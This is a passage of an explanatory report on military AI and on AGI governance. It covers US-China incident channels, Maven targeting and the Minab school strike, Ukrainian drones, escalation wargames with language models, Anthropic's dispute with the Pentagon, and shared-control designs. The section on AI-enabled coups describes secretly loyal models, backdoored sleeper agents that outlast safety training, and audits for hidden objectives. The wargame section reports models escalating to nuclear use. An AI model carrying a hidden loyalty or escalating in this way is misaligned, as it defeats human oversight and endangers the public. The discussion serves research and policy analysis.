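Secrecy would also make it harder for other countries to tell an accident from an attack. The public learned about the July break-in because Hugging Face disclosed it, and OpenAI then let outsiders read more than a thousand records of what its agents had thought and done. A secret project would be unlikely to do the same. If its agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether the break-in was deliberate with only Washington's account to rely on.

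### Can rivals still agree?

The United States and China have begun to prepare for that situation. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with talks on AI to follow in November. CBS News reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details.

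The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In one sentence he spoke of "any military decisions", but he also described the agreement as covering "major military actions" and the launch of a "major military operation". This matters because a rule that covered only major operations would allow a drone to choose its own target in a battle that a general had ordered. AsiaOne's report quotes no text of the agreement and no Chinese official.

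The understanding builds on one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

So governments can reach agreements even while they openly compete for the lead. But the United States and China have agreed only on steps that don't reduce either side's capabilities. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Dodge and Hochberg predict that China will accept controls only where it gains from them. The 2026 understandings don't test that prediction, because they don't limit how much AI either country can build.

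| Understanding | How firm it is | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | A political promise in statements by both governments | Whether anyone answers |
| Memorandum on military crises | A promise to sign | Whether the armed forces follow its procedures |
| Humans in military decisions | An American official's description | Almost nothing |
| Limits on chips or data centres | No agreement | Construction, power use and, with inspectors, the number of chips |

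Nothing in the public accounts indicates that any of these understandings is legally binding. Even binding treaties can lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

The incident channel could be useful without being binding, because both governments want to avoid a war over a mistake. But it works only if people choose to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the American defence secretary.

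The promise about human involvement is much harder to check. An inspector could watch an officer approve a target, but couldn't tell whether the officer had thought about the decision or whether the same software would wait for approval in wartime. Fujimoto and Benz add that research into the inner workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which governments share information about their military AI without agreeing to limits.

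Computing power is the easiest part of AI to monitor, because satellites can see large data centres as they can missile silos. An agreement to limit data centres would therefore be at least partly verifiable. But it would not reveal what was being trained inside them, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Such a limit could therefore delay superintelligence by years, though probably not by decades.

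Sharing safety research needs no verification. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same holds for methods of controlling AI, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. China would have its own reasons to use such methods. But a good method of monitoring a model may also reveal how the model works, so project officials responsible for keeping the model exclusive would be inclined to keep the safety method secret too.

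## What has military AI done in wars and crises so far?

Military AI has helped armed forces find and hit targets much faster, and in Ukraine it has helped increase the losses that attacking ground forces suffer. No public evidence shows that it has prevented a war. In at least one case it brought the United States close to a needless confrontation with China. All of this evidence concerns battlefield AI, and none comes from a war between great powers.

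### Maven and the war on Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners relied heavily on Maven. Maven began as a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. Google gave up its contract for the work in 2018, and Palantir later took over the project. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Maven's main functions are to compare public information with classified databases to find possible targets, match each target with a suitable weapon, and help assess the damage after a strike.

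People still plan attacks. A commander asks for options, and intelligence officers build a database of possible targets and a list of places that nobody may strike, such as schools. A specialist chooses the weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and other staff turn this work into a war plan and then into orders. Maven speeds up several of these stages. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, but much of that work took a few minutes before the attack on Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

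Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates other parts of the system and makes them easier to use, and notes that much of Maven is older than any chatbot. If Defense One is right, removing language models from Maven would slow planners but leave most of its targeting functions in place.

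American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 320 a day after the first day, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). The defence analyst Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, uses a figure of about 500 a day for the opening weeks and calculates that each target got less than three minutes of thought. He calculates this as if one person considered the targets one after another. But many people worked at once, and they had chosen some of the targets before the war began, so the average is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on a particular building.

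### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. By late November, the Pentagon had still not published its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall had separated it from the base for about a decade, and satellite images showed a football pitch and playground markings. One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military. Maven received the site with that label and included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

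Some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag outdated information, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish why. The Pentagon had also made cuts of about 90 percent to several teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blame humans. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that none of the reporting establishes that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time. This probably made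 no difference at Minab, because the mistake was already in the database.

An outdated record can mislead planners whatever software they use. Deadly mistakes also happen without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. A stronger criticism of Maven is that it let planners propose targets faster than anyone could check them. Investigators could test this by comparing the rate of mistaken strikes with that of earlier air campaigns, and by looking at how long staff spent on each target.

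Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some errors. So AI might have saved the school if the armed forces had asked for this function before the war. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026) that armed forces rarely ask for such features (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

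Human approval was not enough. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). People did make that decision at Minab, but they relied on a false description of the building.

### Did AI make the war easier to start?

Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, warn that AI could lower the threshold for going to war. They offer no evidence that it did so in Iran, but it might have done so in several ways. Planning needs fewer people. They cite a Georgetown University investigation which found that one Army corps had used AI to let 20 people do intelligence work that once took 2,000. Flying is also safer, because warnings of Iranian threats that used to take 20 or 30 minutes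 to reach American aircrews now take two or three seconds. The Pentagon also wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which required a very long list of targets at short notice.

The saving in staff is probably the least important, since planners' salaries are a tiny part of the cost of a war. The United States also started large air campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 without modern AI. To show that AI made a difference in 2026, a historian would need a record of the advice President Trump received before the attack, and none is public. AI lowered the threshold for attacking if his advisers forecast a shorter war or fewer American deaths because of Maven, and he would have rejected the plan without that forecast.

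The United States did not get a short war. Cooper says his forces achieved their objectives in less than 40 days. But in July he reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, targeting software may encourage wars mainly by making them look easier beforehand than they turn out to be. But the experience could make the next president more cautious, because Trump and Vice-President Vance have both acknowledged that the war probably hurt their party in the November elections.

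American superiority did not stop Iran from retaliating. An Army report describes Iran's opening attacks on American bases as the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The defenders intercepted most of it, but one undetected drone killed six soldiers in Kuwait. This is only slight evidence against deterrence, because a government already under heavy attack has little reason to hold back.

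More important, the side with the better AI began the war. This fits Monteiro's argument that a state with no equal tends to fight weaker opponents. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its experience is weak evidence of how the United States would treat China.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides much more evidence on whether AI favours attack or defence. Ukraine's general staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or permanently put out of action in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of these casualties, about 70 percent, to drones (The Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). Drones now threaten anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front, and Russia has largely stopped using tanks in its assaults.

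The figures come from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials check each hit on video, but units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange the points for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can.

Many of these drones have no AI, or use it only in the last part of the flight. A pilot steers the drone towards its target by radio, and Russian jamming often breaks the connection. With AI guidance, the drone can then continue to a chosen target by itself. Longer-range drones can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

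AI guidance became common on short-range drones in 2025 and on medium-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets, explosive drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, in three months of 2026. A defence source told Janes (2026) that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting. AI also helps against incoming drones. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that in one combat trial, an interceptor automatically carried out 95 percent of the steps from its launch to the destruction of a Russian Shahed drone.

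Ukraine's drone strikes increased sharply between March and September, but Russian casualties from drones did not. Ukraine recorded about 157,200 strikes in March and 255,930 in September, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026). Drones caused almost 34,000 Russian casualties in March and slightly fewer in September, so the number of strikes per casualty rose from about 4.6 to 7.8. Operators may have been aiming at more vehicles and warehouses, or Russian soldiers may have become better at hiding and spreading out.

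The side using the drones still spends very little money and loses very few people. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its military, spent an average of $1,050 for each Russian soldier they killed or wounded in the autumn of 2026, and lost 82 of their own people, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). These figures leave out the infantry who hold the ground in front of the drone crews.

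This record supports the argument that cheap drones can help a defender by denying an attacker quick gains, but it does not show that they deter attacks. Russia invaded in 2022, before either side had drones on this scale, and it has kept attacking despite enormous losses. A government deciding whether to start a war might take those losses more seriously than one already committed to fighting, so the example of Ukraine's drones could still discourage an invasion elsewhere.

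Drones are also used to attack. Russia used them in January 2026 to attack supply routes up to 100 kilometres behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Ukraine has struck targets almost 3,000 kilometres away.

Both Russia and Ukraine now use AI-guided drones. According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the analyst Rob Lee says that Russia's target recognition still makes many mistakes. Even so, Ukraine's lead in AI-guided drones has not lasted long enough to decide the war.

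A 2026 RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, examines the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. RAND expects AI to make large numbers of cheap weapons more valuable, and the fighting on Ukraine's front line supports this.

The evidence on hiding is less clear. RAND's researchers think AI could help the hider through deception as much as it helps the finder. Vehicles that move near the Ukrainian front rarely survive, but the head of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Iran could still strike after the United States had attacked most of the targets on its list. This partly supports the view that mobile nuclear missiles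 would be hard to find, though a country would probably take far more trouble to hide nuclear weapons.

The two wars offer conflicting evidence on whether military AI centralizes command. Maven brings information together at a headquarters, while Ukrainian units choose much of their own equipment and adapt quickly. Neither war has produced much public evidence on the cyber competition.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

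In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. CNN broke the story in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four anonymous sources.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command received information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and put it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted signals and wrongly indicated that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when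 officials examined the report more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and did not say where it was going. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and what made the officials look again. Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

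One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but a boarding might also have ended in an embarrassed apology. American intelligence made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting.

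In 2026, AI seems to have produced the false conclusion and made it look like a finished report, which officers are used to trusting. Intelligence experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* say American agencies have no common standard for checking what such tools produce. A human check did work in the end. Nobody outside the government knows how many other AI-assisted reports contain serious errors, or whether analysts working without AI make fewer, so we can't conclude from one near miss that AI has made such crises more common.

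People made every decision in this case, so the November understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement would not have prevented it. A rule requiring reports to disclose any use of AI might have prompted an earlier check.

The incident also shows how a war with a smaller country could involve a great power by accident. Kempkey and colleagues divide this path into stages: a smaller war begins, great powers become involved on opposite sides, the conflict escalates, and efforts to calm it fail. They think it somewhat likely that AI will make this path more dangerous by increasing the pressure to escalate and making crises harder to calm. They stress that they are judging the direction of the change, not its size.

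### Simulated crises

Because real cases are so rare, researchers also use games. In a 2024 study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now obsolete, tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual training to make it safe and helpful, which suggests that a model's training matters a good deal.

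Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, the 2026 study in which nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. Three models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games, and no model ever chose to surrender or give in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

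These results are a good reason not to let such models advise a president on nuclear weapons without much more testing, but they don't reliably show how often real crises would escalate. Payne's players faced a severe crisis with many nuclear options. If adding a deadline can change a model's behaviour so much, other features of the game probably matter too.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts playing the same roles in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on many specific actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, though such people would presumably act very differently in a real crisis.

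Games with human players also suggest that autonomous weapons can cause accidental escalation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by RAND researchers, describes a wargame set in East Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a more recent game, in which players acting as Chinese generals insisted on giving the final order before an AI weapon could fire. The weapon malfunctioned and killed American sailors anyway, bringing China and the United States to the brink of war. The organisers probably wrote the malfunction into the scenario, so the game is evidence of how people react to an accident, not of how likely one is.

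Other research suggests that unmanned weapons can make a crisis easier to control. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players retaliated less forcefully when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down an aircraft with a crew. This matches what happened in June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then cancelled it, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But governments may also send drones to places where they would never risk a pilot, which could cause more incidents, though most would be less dangerous.

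## Who would hold power inside the project and the alliance?

If Washington ran the project, most of the power would probably go to the president and the few officials who controlled the systems. While the government depends on companies, they can refuse some of its demands, and allies can use their chips and factories to bargain. Both would lose much of that influence once the project succeeded.

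### The executive branch

A leader who wants to break the law needs soldiers to surround buildings, analysts to find people, and officials to pass on orders, and sometimes they refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly held back from using force, and lawmakers voted within hours to lift it.

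Amodei fears that AI could remove this safeguard. An armed drone will hold back from an attack only if somebody has designed it to. The Army corps that used AI to do 2,000 people's intelligence work with 20 also cut the number of people who might object or talk to a journalist by 99 percent.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the British research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. Someone who helps build a system could make it secretly loyal, so that it works normally for everyone until the person it secretly serves needs it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and set huge numbers of copies to work on planning, hacking and weapons design, with no human colleagues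 to notice.

Researchers have built small versions of secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model to misbehave when given a trigger, and it continued to do so after standard safety training. In a later Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams discovered the aim that colleagues had hidden in a model. The fourth team, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. Inspectors from Congress or an allied government would therefore need to examine the weights or training data of the project's models, and officials trying to keep those models secret would be reluctant to let them.

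Davidson and colleagues propose rules against using AI for a coup, backed by technical checks. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup and to put the law above any individual's orders. Auditors would check models for secret loyalties, and good security would stop insiders from tampering with them. Several independent bodies would have access to the best systems, so that no small group had sole access. This last safeguard conflicts most directly with the project. Karp and Zamiska want exclusive control of the technology to keep it from foreign rivals, but keeping a system secret from China would probably also mean keeping it secret from most of Congress.

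Today's AI systems are nowhere near replacing the people a coup requires. Maven, for example, still depends on commanders, lawyers and weapons specialists. But the danger would begin well before AI could do most military jobs, because plotters have only ever needed enough force to hold a few buildings while everyone else waits to see who wins.

The US president already has sole power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons notes that polls show most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on using the weapons first. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. Gibbons compares the president's power with that of the heads of AI companies, but the comparison is limited because the harm from a model they release comes later, when other people misuse it.

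A president's nuclear order still has to pass through the officers who turn the keys. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in Richard Nixon's last year as president, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. His legal authority to do that was doubtful, and it could have worked only because the president needed other people to launch the weapons. The president has sole authority to order a launch because missiles could arrive in half an hour, but officials can take weeks over most decisions about AI, such as whom a model should obey or who may retrain it.

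### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 is the best evidence of how much a company can refuse. When it began, Claude was the only AI model the government had authorised for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). Pentagon officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* say Anthropic originally presented 25 pages of restrictions. After months of talks, two restrictions remained: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons.

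Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, considers mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democracy even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thinks autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary, but that today's models are too unreliable to control them. Hegseth answered that Raytheon does not tell the government how to use its missiles. That is a fair point about who should command a war, but AI, unlike a missile, could be used to compile a file on every citizen.

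The Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, Fortune reported. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to Quartz. The war against Iran began the next day, and the armed forces went on using Claude in it.

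The government found it hard to give up Anthropic's best work. The National Security Agency kept using Mythos on an "experimental" basis, to test American defences and look for weaknesses in foreign networks. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to wait. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90 percent of classified work, including all of Maven's, had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

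Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that the Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from its systems and contracts, but Lin's ruling against the wider restrictions still stands.

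Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. In an interview that same day, quoted in *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and complained that the company also forbids battlefield management and weapons development. His list is much broader than Amodei's two exceptions, and in February Amodei listed operational planning among Claude's existing military uses.

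OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like those it rejected from Anthropic. The wording may differ, or the disagreement may have been over who enforces the limits. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, stressed that Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage" when commanders needed it.

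This reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent an AI-enabled coup. Davidson and colleagues propose models that refuse unlawful orders as one of their main safeguards, but a company that builds such a model now risks exclusion if the Pentagon dislikes the refusals. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that was open about its restrictions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which seventeen former national security officials warned that no company could promise safe products if any safeguard might bring a designation.

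Congress could remove much of the difficulty by writing the limits into law for every supplier. Commanders would then know in advance what a model would refuse to do, and no chief executive would have chosen the rules.

Competition protected both sides in this dispute. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Anthropic had enough other customers to go public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A single national project would remove both the other suppliers and the other customers. Michael himself called relying on one model a mistake, because its developer might have fallen behind, and said the Pentagon's priority was now to have several.

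### Nationalisation and public stakes

The dispute revived the idea that the government might take over the AI companies. Karp used the prospect as a threat, warning that it would happen if Silicon Valley destroyed white-collar jobs while refusing to help the armed forces. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that a private company may be the wrong owner for AGI. He said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current course. Futurism quotes both men.

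Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects this proposal, full nationalisation, and the smaller stakes that Trump's officials have discussed. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that if the government owned the companies, officials would end up choosing the winners. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

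Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, takes a middle position on government ownership of AI companies. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Kalash thinks a small stake could give the public a fair return for the computing, energy and contracts the state provides, but he sees an obvious conflict of interest. A 5 percent stake in a $2 trillion company is worth $100 billion, so the government could lose billions by suing the company or stopping a dangerous release. Kalash would put the shares in a separate public fund with few or no votes and no say over what the models produce.

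His safeguards would make a stake fairly harmless, but they would also make it useless for control. The public would receive dividends while the same executives made the decisions. Sanders's 50 percent stake would be different if the shares carried votes, because whoever appointed the government's directors could then block a chief executive's plans. The president would probably appoint those directors, unless Congress arranged otherwise.

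### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several competing ones. Merging the companies would reduce the race between them. But regulation could do some of that too, and competitors have reasons to expose each other's failures and publish safety research.

The effect on the race with China is less certain. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. But a large official project might be slow and bureaucratic, and it might prompt China to merge its own efforts or blockade Taiwan. Forethought adds that a project meant to beat China might be politically harder to pause, however far ahead it was. Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of the lead depends on politicians agreeing to stop a race on which they have just spent trillions of dollars.

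A single project could also make security better or worse. It would have fewer systems to guard and more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would be a more valuable target, and a very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than the companies have now. Forethought thinks centralisation is more likely to keep model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

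The project's clearest effect would be to concentrate power. It would leave no rival developers with the skill to find a hidden loyalty in its models, and no commercial reason to let the public use the best ones. The project would also be much closer to the president. Its designers could reduce this concentration by letting companies adapt and sell its models, or by limiting its legal powers. But officials could later reverse those policies more easily than they could get rid of a competitor.

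Forethought's best guess is that one project would be worse overall, mainly because of this concentration of power, although it calls the question very unclear and says readers should not be confident in centralisation. Its guess also depends on the optimistic view that regulating the harmful effects of racing between companies is "pretty feasible", but the American rules introduced since then are mostly voluntary. A well-designed single project could be safer than several badly regulated companies, but neither a well-designed project nor a well-designed system for regulating companies exists yet.

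### What would the allies control?

The simplest arrangement would keep everything under American control and give allies access. NATO already shares nuclear weapons in roughly this way. American bombs sit at bases in several European countries whose own aircraft could carry them, but the United States keeps custody and its president must authorise their use. Allies would have no veto over AI, and Washington could cut them off, as it did all foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 and Britain's nuclear scientists in 1946.

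The defensive coalition that Zelikow and his co-authors propose would be looser, with each country keeping whatever models it had. Members would not need a veto, because nobody could commit them to anything, and they would lose little beyond shared warnings if they left. It would concentrate the least power, but it would not produce exclusive control.

The philosopher Will MacAskill proposes a much more detailed plan in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He bases it on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need the consortium's approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations, about twice the computation used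 to train Grok 4.

The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what rules to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, and so could any four founders.

The founders' separate vote is essential, but MacAskill's draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. The treaty ties votes to shares, sets aside 23 percent of the shares for later buyers, and allows companies to buy shares but not to vote. If companies bought all 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, which is just enough to make every major decision alone.

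MacAskill would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders. A technique called secret sharing can split an encryption key so that a chosen number of parts recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing. Suppose the United States holds four of 12 parts, the eight allies hold one each, and recovery takes nine. The United States would then need five allies, and the allies could not act without the United States. The weights would be vulnerable while the model runs, because a data centre has to reassemble them. Half the computing power would be on American soil, where American guards could perhaps copy the weights.

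As a further check, the leaders of all nine countries would each have a switch that could shut down the data centres. If each leader had a 2 percent chance of using the switch by mistake or under foreign pressure in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 17 percent. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse this arrangement. As an alternative, he suggests that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

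Shared control would be harder still for battlefield AI, because nobody could keep the weights split into nine pieces when every ship and drone needs a copy. Britain and the United States shared control of 60 Thor nuclear missiles from 1959 to 1963, with an officer from each country holding a key, but those were a few large weapons at fixed sites. A veto could also weaken deterrence, since China could concentrate its threats on the most nervous ally.

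A joint international laboratory would give members more equal control than MacAskill's consortium would. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single secure institution that alone could develop the most advanced AI. The usual precedent for joint research is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote. But CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, which is nearly the opposite of what Karp and Zamiska want. The host country's soldiers could also seize a joint laboratory.

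| Design | Who holds the weights | Who can block a major decision | What a member loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| American control, allied access | The United States | The United States | Access |
| Zelikow's coalition | Each country or company keeps its own | Each country decides for itself | Shared warnings and defences |
| MacAskill's consortium | Nine founders, in encrypted parts | The United States, or any four founders | Probably its profits and access to chips |
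| Joint laboratory | The laboratory, on a host's territory | A majority, if each member has one vote | Its share of the laboratory |

MacAskill's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal, so the entry on leaving his consortium is partly a guess. The gap is serious because a departing country would take its scientists' knowledge with it, as Britain did after 1946, and might have half-finished data centres on its soil.

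MacAskill thinks allies could persuade Washington to share control by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China or build a rival project, as Europeans did with Airbus. These threats would be strongest before the project had its chips. Allies that wanted a vote or part of the key would have to secure it before delivering the machines, because an American promise to share power later would have the same weakness as a promise to China to show restraint.

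The United States has its own reason to be wary, because it could lose influence when a temporary agreement is replaced. It held about 61 percent of Intelsat under the interim agreement of 1964, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40 percent of the votes. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with new terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

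### How would outsiders respond?

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. China might do the same with AI, or put more effort into theft and sabotage. To discourage this, MacAskill proposes inviting China to join and giving countries that stay out but behave well a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the consortium would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that attacked members or trained very large models without permission would lose all AI-related trade.

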